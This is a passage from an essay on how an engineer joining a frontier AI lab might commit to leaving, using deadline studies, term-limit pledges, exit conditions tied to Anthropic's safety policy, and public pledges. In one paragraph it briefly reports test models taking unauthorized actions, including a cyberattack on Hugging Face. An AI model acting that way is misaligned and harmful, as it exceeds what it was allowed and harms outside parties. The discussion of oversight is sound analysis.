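Two other experiments were no more encouraging. Bisin and Hyndman (2020), in *Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment*, gave students tasks that they could not hand in after the deadline. The students wanted deadlines, but having them didn't raise the share who finished. Hyndman and Bisin later explained that people put the work off until shortly before the deadline and then ran out of time, because they had misjudged how hard it would be. They also describe an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), who offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study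 in five weeks. More than 60% of those with only the final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log about 12 hours in each of the first four weeks.

These were small tasks for small sums, and most of the participants were students. The experiments also measured how much people finished and how well, whereas Ruth needs to do one thing by a certain day. Hyndman and Bisin find that intermediate deadlines get people to finish tasks earlier, which is what she wants. Still, many more people clearly want a deadline than benefit from one.

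The most useful warning for Ruth is probably about running out of time. Finding a good job could take six months, so even a very firm date in December won't help her if she starts looking in November.

A deadline can also make Ruth leave at a bad moment. Hyndman and Bisin (2021), in *Procrastination, Self-Imposed Deadlines and Other Commitment Devices*, model a person for whom the difficulty of a task varies at random, and who sensibly waits until it is easy enough. An earlier deadline gives that person fewer chances to find such a moment. If the nonprofit has no vacancy in December but expects one in March, Ruth would do better to wait, provided she really would leave in March.

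### Politicians who promised to leave

Some members of the US Congress have promised to give up a desirable job on a date chosen years in advance, which is much more like what Ruth plans. In the 1990s, many candidates pledged to serve only a certain number of terms. After the Supreme Court ruled in 1995 that states could not impose such limits on Congress, keeping the pledge was up to each member.

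At first, most members of Congress who had pledged to limit their terms kept their pledges. The Congressional Research Service's *Term Limits for Members of Congress* (2000) reported that 59 sitting members had made a pledge and that ten of them were due to leave at the end of 2000. Seven said they would go. The other three ran again and won. By September 2005, Roll Call's *Promises to Keep* (2005) counted 21 members who had kept their pledges and 20 who had abandoned them since 2000. Ten more were due to leave in 2006, and PR Watch's *Remember Those Term-Limit Pledges?* (2006) found that all ten were running again.

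Seven of the ten in 2006 had promised to leave after twelve years, whereas several of those who left in 2000 had promised six or eight. This is weak evidence that people find shorter limits easier to keep, because the other three in 2006 had promised only six years, the numbers are small, and enthusiasm for term limits had faded by 2006.

Most of them seem to have suffered little for breaking the promise. The campaign group U.S. Term Limits announced plans to spend $20 million around the 2000 elections and promised to try to defeat pledge-breakers, yet all three won. Many members also had little to fear from voters. Reason's April 2006 column *Putting Politics Before Principle* covered nine House Republicans who were breaking pledges that year, eight of whom had won at least 60% of the vote at the previous election.

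Breaking his term-limit pledge may eventually have hurt George Nethercutt politically. He beat the sitting Speaker of the House in 1994 with the help of $350,000 of advertising from term-limit groups, then broke his pledge to serve only three terms and won two more. In 2004 he lost a Senate race. Townhall (2018) attributes the loss partly to the broken pledge, but the column's author campaigns for term limits, and candidates lose Senate races for many reasons.

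The members' excuses would sound familiar in an AI company. Martin Meehan of Massachusetts argued that he could do more for his district by staying longer, and even the Cato Institute, a think tank that criticized him for breaking his pledge, agreed. Zach Wamp of Tennessee said he felt he should renew his commitment to public service after the September 11 attacks. Ron Johnson, a senator from Wisconsin, said his pledge had assumed that Democrats would not control the whole government (McFall, 2021, *Wisconsin GOP Sen. Ron Johnson undecided on 2022 reelect bid*). He ran again and won. Glenn Grothman, also from Wisconsin, had promised to stay no more than ten years. When he announced he was running for a sixth term, he said he hadn't thought much about the pledge, according to The Badger Herald, a student newspaper.

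Others left even though they had strong reasons to stay. Tillie Fowler of Florida was the fifth-ranking Republican in the House when she kept the promise to leave that she had made eight years earlier (Reason, 2005). Matt Salmon of Arizona told CBS News that he was leaving "because I said I'd do it".

Roughly half of the pledges due by 2005 were kept, and a smaller share of later ones. A 50% chance of leaving would be slightly more than the 45% Ruth needs if her alternative is a harmless job, but less than the 82% she needs if she could go straight into safety work. Her odds may differ from the politicians', though. Some of them probably made the promise to win votes and never much wanted to leave, whereas Ruth is making hers because she wants to leave. On the other hand, their promises were public and precise, and they knew that opponents would remind voters of them. If nobody else knows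 Ruth's date, she can miss it without embarrassment.

### How the date slips

Meehan's argument is tempting for Ruth because it is the career-capital argument she began with. An extra year nearly always makes her somewhat more useful, but to justify staying, she also has to show that the gain is worth more than a year of safety work. That comparison is easy to forget when the gain is obvious.

At a frontier company, the reason to stay past the date will often be one more model. There is usually another one in training, and an employee who planned to leave in December 2029 may then be a few months from finishing something important. Leaving would let down her team, and she would miss seeing how the model turned out. Both would still be true in June, when the next model is under way. She could allow for this at the start by letting herself extend the date once, by no more than three months,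 to hand over her work. A model release would not justify a second extension.

A promotion shortly before the date is harder to deal with, because it may really change what Ruth could achieve by staying. The Los Angeles Times' *Incumbents Balk at Self-Imposed Checkout Times* reported that leadership posts had complicated the decision for both Fowler and J. C. Watts of Oklahoma, who had just become the fourth-ranking House Republican. Fowler left, while Watts ran again and served a fourth term. If Ruth becomes head of her team in October 2029, she can tell herself that her old plan was meant for a junior engineer. But she will still be making training runs cheaper, with more people helping her. She could tell her manager a year ahead that she is leaving, which would make a late promotion less likely, but she might also lose the most interesting projects in her last year.

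She may also reach the date without another job lined up. Resigning then is a bigger step than changing jobs, and waiting a little longer for the right opening will seem prudent. With enough savings, she could leave anyway and search full-time. She should also check her date against the company's vesting schedule, since shares due to vest in February would make it easy to justify staying past December.

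### A date alone, a review or a job to go to

A plain date is easy to set and can't be misread. It suits someone like Salmon, who would feel bound by having said it. It is a poor choice for someone who often misses her own deadlines, and the experiments suggest that many people do.

Adding a review prompts Ruth to compare her job with the alternatives, which should help if she would otherwise stay out of habit. It also lets her use what she has learned by then, which might be that the nonprofit has closed or that a better safety job will open in the spring. But if she runs the review alone, she may just decide to stay every year. To guard against this, she can make leaving the default and stay only for one of a few reasons she wrote down in 2026. She should also hold the review by the spring of 2029, so that she still has time to find a job.

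An agreed next post is the strongest of these arrangements. It comes closest to a real last chance, Ruth would do much of the work of leaving before the date arrives, and somebody would be expecting her. But few employers will hold a job open for three years, so she can't arrange this before she starts. She could instead set herself earlier dates: a review in March 2029, applications by May and a signed offer by September. She could miss these too, but missing the May deadline would at least warn her while she could still do something about it.

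Medicine has a stricter version, the return-of-service scheme. A government or other funder pays for a doctor's training, and the doctor agrees to work for some years in a place that is short of doctors. Doctors who don't serve usually have to repay the money, sometimes with a penalty, so many schemes effectively let them buy their way out. A funder of safety research could similarly pay for the end of Ruth's doctorate in exchange for three years of safety work from 2030. But with three years of a frontier company's salary, she could easily afford an ordinary repayment. She would also have more reason to buy her way out than a doctor finishing training, because she would already have a better-paid job that she could keep.

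Even a firm job offer works only if Ruth still wants the job. If she has come to believe that AI risk is overblown, she will see the monthly benefit *b* of doing safety work as close to zero, which makes β*bN* close to zero too, however many years she has left. She would then let the offer lapse without feeling any loss.

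## Exit conditions: deciding in advance what would make one leave

A leaving date alone would give Ruth no reason to leave early if her company did something in 2027 that she would now find intolerable. An exit condition obliges her to resign or formally reconsider when such an event occurs, even if her leaving date is far off.

AI companies have tried something similar with their models. In September 2023 Anthropic adopted a safety policy built on if-then commitments. If a model became capable of certain dangerous things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, or pause if it couldn't introduce them in time. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. At least one employee had tied his own exit condition to that policy, so Ruth can learn from what happened to both.

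### The parts of a condition

Suppose Ruth plans to leave if her company releases a model that has failed its own safety tests. She would struggle to apply this condition, though it sounds definite. A usable condition specifies the event, how serious it must be, who judges whether the condition is met, what she will do and by when.

| Part | Ruth's first version | A version she could apply |
|---|---|---|
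| Event | The company releases a model | The company releases a model or lets its own staff use it widely |
| Threshold | The model failed safety tests | The company reports a risk above its own limit, or can't rule one out |
| Judge | Ruth, presumably | Ruth, with a friend in safety research deciding doubtful cases |
| Action | Leave | Resign, unless one of the exceptions she wrote down in 2026 applies |
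| Time allowed | None | Two weeks to decide, three months to be gone |

An exit condition has to cover use inside the company as well as release, because a model can do harm before it is released. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, describes how models that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing took unauthorized actions in the outside world, including a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. A condition that mentions only releases would also never apply to a company that kept its strongest models to itself.

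When it announced the new policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its preset capability thresholds had been far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models eventually passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

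If Ruth waits for proof that a model is dangerous, she may never get it. Anthropic faced this problem and introduced the safeguards even when it was unsure whether a model had crossed the line. Ruth could similarly treat a model as dangerous whenever the company can't rule that out, though this would cause more false alarms.

The choice of judge matters because judges have interests. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, says one justification for rewriting the policy was that the old version gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, since it would then have to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. Ruth would have the same kind of reason not to declare her exit condition met if she were its only judge, since she could lose her job.

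Different events can call for different actions, as in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors and about to develop a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If a competitor adopts a better safety measure that Anthropic could match at no greater cost, Anthropic promises only "a significant effort" to catch up. Ruth could likewise resign over a few events and hold a formal review after others. In these reviews, as in the one before her leaving date, she should have to leave unless one of her written exceptions applies.

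She also needs a time limit for acting, or she could spend every month expecting to resign the next. It should start on a day she can identify, such as the day she hears about the event. Three months may be too short to find a good job, so keeping to the limit depends on having savings or having kept in touch with the nonprofit.

### The company, the role, her beliefs and what she has learned

Ruth will probably think first of conditions about her company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it. If he is right, it makes sense to watch a company's choices. But Ruth would often have to rely on information that the company controls, and she may know things that she can't show to an outside friend. Anthropic, for example, promises to share complete risk reports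 with its regular staff but removes sensitive details from the public versions. If she wants somebody else to judge whether a condition has been met, she should choose events that will become public.

Conditions about Ruth's own role are easier for her to check because she will be there when it changes. She will be doing capabilities work from her first day, so she can't resolve, as a safety researcher might, to leave if managers move her onto it. But she could hold a review if she is promoted or if the company forbids her to discuss safety concerns with outsiders. She could also limit the work she does, for instance by agreeing to make training runs cheaper but refusing to help build systems that do AI research without human supervision.

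Conditions about beliefs are the hardest to use, as Jacob Coxon's resignation illustrates. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which makes him more like Ruth than most people who have left publicly. He resigned in September 2026 and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Nolan reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with some of what Coxon had said. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, but he was still working there.

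An alignment researcher may reasonably see a high risk as a reason to stay, but someone who makes models more powerful has less of an excuse to do so. So if Ruth writes "I will leave if I think the risk is above 10%", she should also write down why a number that high would make her present job wrong. Otherwise, she may reach 10% and adopt Hubinger's reasons for staying, even though Hubinger does alignment research and she doesn't.

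She also needs a condition that applies if she becomes *less* worried. To guard against the value drift that Expert 4 feared, she could resolve to write down the argument that changed her mind and show it to somebody who still disagrees if her estimate of the risk halves. If she can't produce an argument, her values have probably drifted. A formal review would be fairer than automatic resignation if she can produce one, because she may have learned something.

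Only someone with a plan like Ruth's would need "having learned enough" as an exit condition. She is taking the job to gain skills, so once she has them, she has lost her main reason to be there. But she could always tell herself that she isn't quite ready.

The invented figures behind her leaving date can be turned into a condition. Let *P* be how productive she would be in safety work if she left now, with 1 as her level when she started. Let *g* be what another six months in the job would add to *P*, and let *T* be the number of useful years that would remain after those six months. By staying, she gains *gT* years of safety work and gives up *P*/2. Leaving aside the harm from her capabilities work, she should leave when

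*g* < *P* / (2*T*).

After 18 months, *P* is 1.36. If the useful period lasts ten years, *T* is 8, so another six months would have to add at least 8.5 percentage points. Ruth expects 7, so she leaves. If the useful period is only five years, the required gain is already 14 points after her first six months, and she expects 12, so she would leave then. Unlike a fixed date, this condition changes with new evidence. If Ruth sees good evidence in early 2028 that the useful period will end sooner than she thought, *T* falls, the required gain rises, and she may have to leave at once.

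The weak point is *g*, because she has to estimate how much more she will learn. She could get a better answer by applying for the job she eventually wants. If the nonprofit makes her an offer at the level she was aiming for, she has learned enough, even if she doesn't feel ready. If it turns her down and explains why, she will know what to work on next. She could apply once a year from the end of 2027, which would take a few days each time.

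### One employee's written lines

An Anthropic employee, apparently Zac Hatfield-Dodds of its technical staff, has described a list of personal exit conditions. He wrote some of them before joining the company in 2021 and added others when the company created the rules or institutions they refer to. He calls some of them hard lines, which depend on an event, and others soft lines, which depend on his best judgment. In the economists' sense, they are all soft commitments, because he faces no penalty for ignoring them. He also committed not to count his pay, or donations he had pledged, as a reason to stay or keep quiet.

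He preferred not to publish the whole list but gave four examples of things that would make him quit:

- He comes to think that Anthropic is, on balance, bad for the world.
- The company abolishes its Long-Term Benefit Trust without a good replacement.
- The company severely or willfully violates its safety policy, or misleads the public about it.
- He loses trust in the integrity of its leaders.

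Whether Anthropic is bad for the world is surely the right question, but writing it down as an exit condition gives him little protection. If he gradually absorbed his colleagues' outlook, he would judge the company by it, and he could keep trusting its leaders for the same reason. The written conditions may still be worth having, since someone who has written "I would quit if I lost trust" may at least notice when that trust is fading.

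The line about the Trust looks firmer, because anybody can find out whether the Trust still exists. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the legal power to appoint a majority of Anthropic's board. Critics told the employee that the Trust's existence wasn't the problem. They thought that it exercised little real oversight and that the company's leaders strongly influenced its appointments. He replied that influence is very different from formal control, and that the company couldn't normally take away the Trust's power without the Trust's consent.

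He may be right about the Trust, but the critics had found a gap in his condition. The Trust could survive on paper and do nothing for years without ever giving him a reason to leave. He could have closed the gap by naming something the Trust must do, such as fill a vacant board seat within six months. The Trust has since become stronger, at least on paper. In April 2026 Anthropic let it request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers.

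His line about the safety policy depends on his judgment as well as on an event, because "severe" and "willful" are matters of degree. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed a set of model evaluations three days after the policy's deadline. The delay broke the policy, but hardly anyone would call it severe. Without the word "severe", his condition would have required him to resign over that delay, but including the word means he has to decide how serious a violation must be to count.

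### Whether the new policy crossed a line

The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy tested the list. Williams and Freund explain that the old policy had implied Anthropic would hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until its safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In the new version, Anthropic turned many of the more demanding measures into recommendations for the whole industry and said it could not commit to following them alone. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

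One critic asked the employee why this didn't meet his condition. If the rewrite wasn't a violation even in spirit, the critic couldn't see what would be, short of the employee deciding that the whole company was bad for the world. The employee answered that "updating and violating a policy are completely different actions". He gave five examples of what would count:

- Going ahead because competitors' models are just as risky, without approval from the board and the Trust.
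- Breaking the promise to delay when Anthropic is clearly in the lead.
- Knowingly putting misleading content in a risk report.
- Removing too much from the reports that outside reviewers see.
- Retaliating against someone who reports a breach of the policy.

He also thought the new policy suited the situation better than the old one. Governments had done less about catastrophic risk than he had hoped in 2023 and 2024, and several competitors had made only minimal safety commitments. He accepted that a bad rewrite could cross his lines about trust or about the company's effect on the world, but he thought this one didn't.

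Another critic addressed the rest of the condition, which concerned misleading the public. This critic argued that most people had understood Anthropic to mean "we won't do this", when it meant "we won't do this unless we publicly change our mind first". The critic added that the company could easily have corrected the misunderstanding but had not.

This seems to me the stronger objection, because people on both sides accept much of its factual basis. Karnofsky (2026), the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the company could always revise the policy, but grants that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast". Williams and Freund, who came to view the new policy fairly favorably, also think that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

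Some Anthropic staff had encouraged that reading. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to a mast. The post also quotes an earlier exchange in which Hubinger told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were "very clear". Hubinger later explained that he had meant only that the text was clear, not that it would never change.

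On a literal reading, Anthropic didn't violate the policy, because the policy allowed revisions. Whether it crossed the employee's line by misleading the public depends on whether "misleading" requires an intention to deceive or leaving a convenient misunderstanding in place is enough. He hadn't decided that in advance, so he had to decide it afterwards, while working for the company and believing that it had made the right decision. He may well have reached the right answer, but a condition that depends on such a judgment can't do much to protect him from bias.

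### A condition that somebody else can rewrite

At least four of his five examples rely on things that the new policy introduced. The risk reports, their outside reviewers and the promise to delay when in the lead all date from February 2026. When the company replaced the policy, a condition that referred to "our policy" began to refer to the new one, which permitted conduct that the old one had prohibited.

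The people who can make that change are also the people the condition is supposed to check. Under the new policy, the chief executive and another senior official propose amendments, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. By July 2026 Anthropic had published nine versions of the policy in less than three years, five of them since that February. Many of the changes were small or made the policy clearer, and some made it stricter. But an employee who has tied his decision to the current version would have to read each new version to know what his condition now means.

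A company can also change its thresholds. Anthropic's old policy set one for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to explain how it had reduced the risk of models pursuing harmful goals of their own. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its latest model had not crossed the threshold, but that this was increasingly hard to rule out with confidence. Two weeks later, the new policy replaced that threshold with a higher one, for models that could compress two years of past AI progress into one.

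Suppose Ruth had worked at Anthropic and had resolved to leave if a model crossed the old threshold without the required explanation. The threshold she relied on would have lost its official force just as it was becoming relevant. Anthropic didn't necessarily move it for convenience. The company had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by that model, although its rules didn't yet require one. But from inside the company, Ruth couldn't easily have told whether the revision was sensible or merely convenient.

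She would be worse off still if she relied on a commitment nobody had written down. Mowshowitz quotes Ruben Bloom, who says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that the company was committed to not pushing the frontier of AI capabilities. The company later pushed it, and people then said it had never promised otherwise, but neither side could prove its case without a written text.

The simplest remedy is for Ruth to copy the passage she cares about into her own plan, with the date, so that her exit condition stays the same even if the company later changes its policy. The condition would then be that the company trains or releases a model that the version of, say, 15 October 2024 would have forbidden.

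The drawback of a fixed copy is that rules written in 2024 may be wrong by 2028. Habryka thinks that Anthropic broke a promise and should answer for it, but he also calls the old policy unworkable and thinks that abandoning it was right. If Ruth applied her copied rule strictly, she might have to resign because her company had corrected a mistake. Karnofsky thinks there are future circumstances in which Anthropic should pause on its own, and he has written some down privately, but he has very little confidence that anyone can specify them well in advance. Too much depends on factors such as the political climate and which evidence people will find convincing.

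Ruth could avoid both problems by making the policy change itself the trigger. If her company amends its policy to allow something that her copy forbids, she holds a review within a month and must leave unless she can explain why the old rule was mistaken. She should try to explain this without citing what competitors are doing, because that argument will always be available. A reader of Anthropic's 2024 policy could have expected this argument, because the policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones.

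It helps to watch what the company does as well as what it writes. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Nine months earlier, it had stopped promising to pause. Someone who resigned in February because Anthropic dropped that promise might now wonder whether leaving was a mistake, although a company can pause releases and keep training models.

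The November pause also bears on a commitment by Mowshowitz. In April 2026 he predicted that Anthropic would go ahead with its models almost whatever the risk. He promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself, and he asked readers to remind him. It was good of him to name an event that would count against his view and to enlist others to watch for it. But he gave no figure for "extended" or "important", so he and his readers could still disagree about whether this pause qualifies.

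### Whether deciding in advance helps

The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer coined the term "implementation intention" for a plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y". Someone who only intends to exercise more has to decide every day whether to go for a run. If she has planned to run on Tuesdays as soon as she gets home, she has already decided, and getting home reminds her. Experiments have generally found that these plans help people do what they intended.

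Most of that evidence concerns actions much smaller than a resignation, such as attending a medical appointment, which people usually still want to do when the time comes. Ruth's condition might come up only once, after two years, in a form she hadn't imagined, and acting on it would mean losing a large salary and a place among her friends. The benefit probably carries over best to small steps she could take before deciding whether to resign. For instance, she could plan that if her company announces a new safety policy, she will compare it with her copy that weekend and send a friend a list of the differences.

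Research on quitting is closer to her situation. Thomas Lee and Terence Mitchell describe different routes by which a shock can lead people to leave a job. Some have no plan, so the shock starts a long comparison of staying with leaving. Others have already decided what they would do, for example that they would stop work when they had a child. When it happens, they leave, often without looking for another job first. An exit condition is meant to give Ruth such a plan.

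However, like the earlier figure on shocks, the account covers only people who left. It is also easier to know whether one has had a child than whether one's employer has willfully broken a policy. The easier Ruth's events are to recognize, the more she can expect deciding in advance to help.

Investors tend to hold on to shares that have lost money, and one who has resolved to sell if a share falls by 20% may find a reason to wait when it does. She can remove this second decision by leaving a stop-loss order with her broker, who then sells without asking her again. Ruth can't do quite the same, since nobody else can resign for her. The closest substitute is probably an adviser who has a copy of her conditions and will call her when one seems to have occurred.

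A manager who promises to drop a new product if it sells badly has a problem more like Ruth's, because when the sales figures arrive he can decide that the target was too strict. In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's classroom exercise, people were more willing to give up on a failing product if someone else had launched it. If the same is true of jobs, someone who had no part in Ruth's decision to join the company would interpret her conditions more strictly than she would.

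### Missed exits and false alarms

A strict interpretation isn't always better, because it can lead Ruth to leave when she should stay. The following example, again with invented numbers, compares that mistake with staying when she should leave.

Suppose the chance that something happens in the next few years that really ought to make her leave is 30%. If she relies on her judgment at the time, she recognizes this in only 40% of the cases in which she should go, because she has so many reasons not to. But she almost never leaves by mistake, doing so in only 2% of the cases in which she should stay. With a preset rule, she leaves in 80% of the cases in which she should, but also in 15% of those in which she shouldn't. Staying wrongly costs 10 units, and leaving wrongly costs 6. This is what would happen to 1,000 people in her position:

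| | Judgment at the time | Preset rule |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, and should (out of 300) | 120 | 240 |
| Stay, but should leave | 180 | 60 |
| Leave, but should stay (out of 700) | 14 | 105 |
| Average loss per person | 1.88 | 1.23 |

The rule does better even though it produces more than seven times as many mistaken exits. About three in ten people who leave because of it should have stayed. Ruth should know this in advance, because if she expects the rule to always be right, she may abandon it the first time it seems doubtful.

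Her choice depends on how bad a mistaken exit would be. If it costs *W* units, the rule is better as long as

0.3 × 0.4 × 10 > 0.7 × 0.13 × *W*,

where 0.4 is the increase in justified exits and 0.13 is the increase in mistaken ones. The left side is 1.2, so the rule stops being better when *W* is more than about 13. For Ruth, *W* is probably low, because a mistaken exit only means that she starts her safety work earlier than would have been ideal. It could be much higher for someone who already does important safety research inside the company and couldn't continue it elsewhere. That person may have good reason to rely more on judgment, as the Anthropic employee did.

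The rule also loses its advantage if the chance that a good reason to leave will arise is below about 16%, given the original costs. A person with better judgment would do better without the rule too. If Ruth could recognize 70% of the cases in which she should leave, with 5% false alarms, her average loss would be 1.11, which is lower than with the rule. Most people would probably like to think their judgment is this good, so Ruth might check hers by asking how often she has left something comfortable at the right time.

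Ruth may do better still by combining the two. Suppose that when the rule's condition for leaving is met, she first holds a review that cancels two-thirds of the mistaken exits but also a tenth of the justified ones. She now leaves in 72% of the cases in which she should and 5% of those in which she shouldn't, and her average loss falls to 1.05. But if the review cancels half of the justified exits, she is back to leaving in only 40% of the cases in which she should, and her loss rises to 2.01, which is worse than having no rule. With these numbers, the review is worth adding only if it preserves at least 83% of the justified exits. It may well preserve fewer if Ruth conducts it alone while her manager is asking her to stay.

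Having more conditions also makes a false alarm more likely. If she has five, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 23%. With ten, it is about 40%. Each false alarm she overrides will probably make the next alarm easier to dismiss. So she would be wise to have only a few conditions that oblige her to resign, perhaps two or three, and let the rest lead only to a review.

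## Public pledges, made alone or with others

Ruth can easily drop a leaving date or an exit condition if nobody else knows about it. In 2026 she could publicly pledge on her website to leave capabilities work by 31 December 2029. The pledge would cost her nothing and nobody could enforce it, so it would be a soft commitment.

### How a promise to other people can bind

Breaking a public promise looks bad. In the present-bias model, with the same numbers as before, Ruth leaves on time if missing the date costs her more than 1.6 units that day. The damage to her reputation could easily exceed that, but it would come later, if at all. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that anyone whose opinion matters to her notices she is still there. Because the embarrassment lies in the future, she also multiplies it by β = 0.7. Being noticed would then have to cost her more than 9 units, nearly the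 whole cost of leaving, to make her go.

She could promise to post a note on 1 January 2030 saying whether she has left. If that makes people certain to notice if she hasn't, a loss of just over 2 units is enough. She should add that being even a day late breaks the promise, because she always thinks she needs only one more month, and most people would forgive a delay that short.

It also matters whose respect she wants. In 2026 that is mostly safety researchers, but by 2029 it may be colleagues who would be delighted if she stayed.

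Ruth may keep her pledge because she wants to be consistent, even if everyone else forgets it. Many people dislike seeing themselves as someone who says one thing and does another. Matt Salmon seems to have felt this when he left Congress because he had said he would. But Ruth could also feel consistent by relabeling her project instead of leaving.

A pledge that many people make together can also create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Fifty engineers may each have doubts about their work and assume that the other forty-nine have none. If all fifty sign a pledge, each learns that she would not be alone if she acted.

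*Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes using this effect on purpose. In February 2026, Alex Turner, then a research scientist there, posted his objections to a possible military contract in an internal discussion channel. He wanted his colleagues to see that they weren't alone in their discomfort. More than 125 of them added a heart, and he then wrote to them privately about a petition.

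Larger groups have since signed statements about AI risk. In July 2026, staff at the biggest AI companies urged the US government to slow the technology down, as ABC11 reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Plus de 1 200 salariés d'OpenAI, Google et Anthropic veulent ralentir l'IA*, reported more than 1,200 signers. They asked the government to act, though, which is much easier than promising to stop work themselves.

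### Pledges to avoid capabilities work

In August 2026 Leo Gao, who had worked at OpenAI for five years, suggested a pledge for safety staff at AI companies. They would promise to:

- do no capabilities work;
- consider before each project, even one billed as safety work, whether it would do more good than harm, and take it on only if it would;
- resist the promotions and respect that capabilities work or "fake safety" might bring them;
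- keep in touch with people outside the frontier companies whose views on safety they respect, and let those people criticize their plans.

Gao added the last item after the initial proposal. He had never formally pledged to follow any of these rules, but he said he had roughly followed them at OpenAI. For example, they had kept him from working directly on making reinforcement learning from human feedback more effective, despite many opportunities.

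Some critics thought the pledge asked too little. One argued that safety staff at these companies advance capabilities work whatever they promise, so they should quit. Another replied that if they did, the companies would become only slightly less competent but much less aware of the risks. This reply assumes that people influence a company more from inside. The first critic cited Daniel Kokotajlo, who they thought did more good by leaving OpenAI than he could have by staying.

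Others thought the pledge asked too much. Contributions to capabilities are often easier to see than contributions to safety, so a conscientious signer might give up valuable safety research to avoid a small amount of harm. One critic expected future alignment techniques to resemble reinforcement learning from human feedback, which advanced both safety and capabilities. On this view, someone who refuses to do any work that advances capabilities will contribute little to safety.

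An alternative wording would have signers choose projects through which they can do close to the most good possible for them, counting any boost to capabilities as a harm. This is closer to what signers should care about, but it relies on estimates that people tend to bend in their own favor. One commenter preferred Gao's version for that reason. Gao's second item has a similar weakness, since signers would have a new motive to convince themselves that their current project was good.

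Somebody else suggested that people worried about AI risk should pledge not to seek jobs at frontier companies. They would then never face the incentives that Gao's signers promise to resist. This pledge is the easiest to check, because others can usually find out where someone works, but it would rule out some useful safety jobs.

Ruth can't take either pledge, because she would break both on her first day. She can promise to leave later, but that promise is weaker. Gao's signers have to turn down capabilities projects from the start, so their colleagues soon learn whether they mean it. Ruth's promise requires nothing of her for three years. During that time she can enjoy the approval of people who worry about AI risk, and nobody can tell her apart from someone who doesn't intend to leave.

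Her pledge could also do harm before it falls due. If she is well known, younger researchers may take it as evidence that a few years of capabilities work is fine for a responsible person. They would see her join but would have to wait until 2030 to see whether she left.

### The 2018 weapons pledge

The best test so far of whether AI researchers keep a public pledge when doing so disadvantages them is a pledge on weapons. In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, announced a pledge not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support others in doing so. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, reported that more than 160 organizations and 2,400 individuals had signed. The online version, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute,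 2018), now lists 5,218 signatures.

Google DeepMind and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, both signed the pledge. Jeff Dean, then head of research at Google's AI division, also signed, according to the World Economic Forum's *These tech leaders have signed a pledge against killer robots* (2018).

In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, in which the company's AI analyzed drone footage for the Pentagon, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms. The company removed those prohibitions in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement.

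The Pentagon then pressed AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused, and the department labeled it a supply-chain risk. On 27 April 2026, more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject a classified deal, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). Google signed at 4 p.m. that day, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

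Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) gives the reported terms. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks and has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. The contract states that the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the US, or for autonomous weapons that people don't properly supervise and control.

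### Whether the deal broke the pledge

Google can argue that it has not broken its pledge. It told Reuters that it remains committed to the consensus against using AI for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that giving the government access to its commercial models is a responsible way to support national security. The Pentagon says it has no interest in weapons that operate without human involvement. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is 'proud' of Pentagon AI contract* quotes a staff memo in which Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote that the company had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days".

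The pledge's accompanying definition also helps Google's case. Conn explained that it covered weapons that kill without a person making the final decision. It excluded the drones of the time, which people controlled, and systems that only defend against other weapons. A general-purpose model that helps an officer plan a mission does not closely fit that definition.

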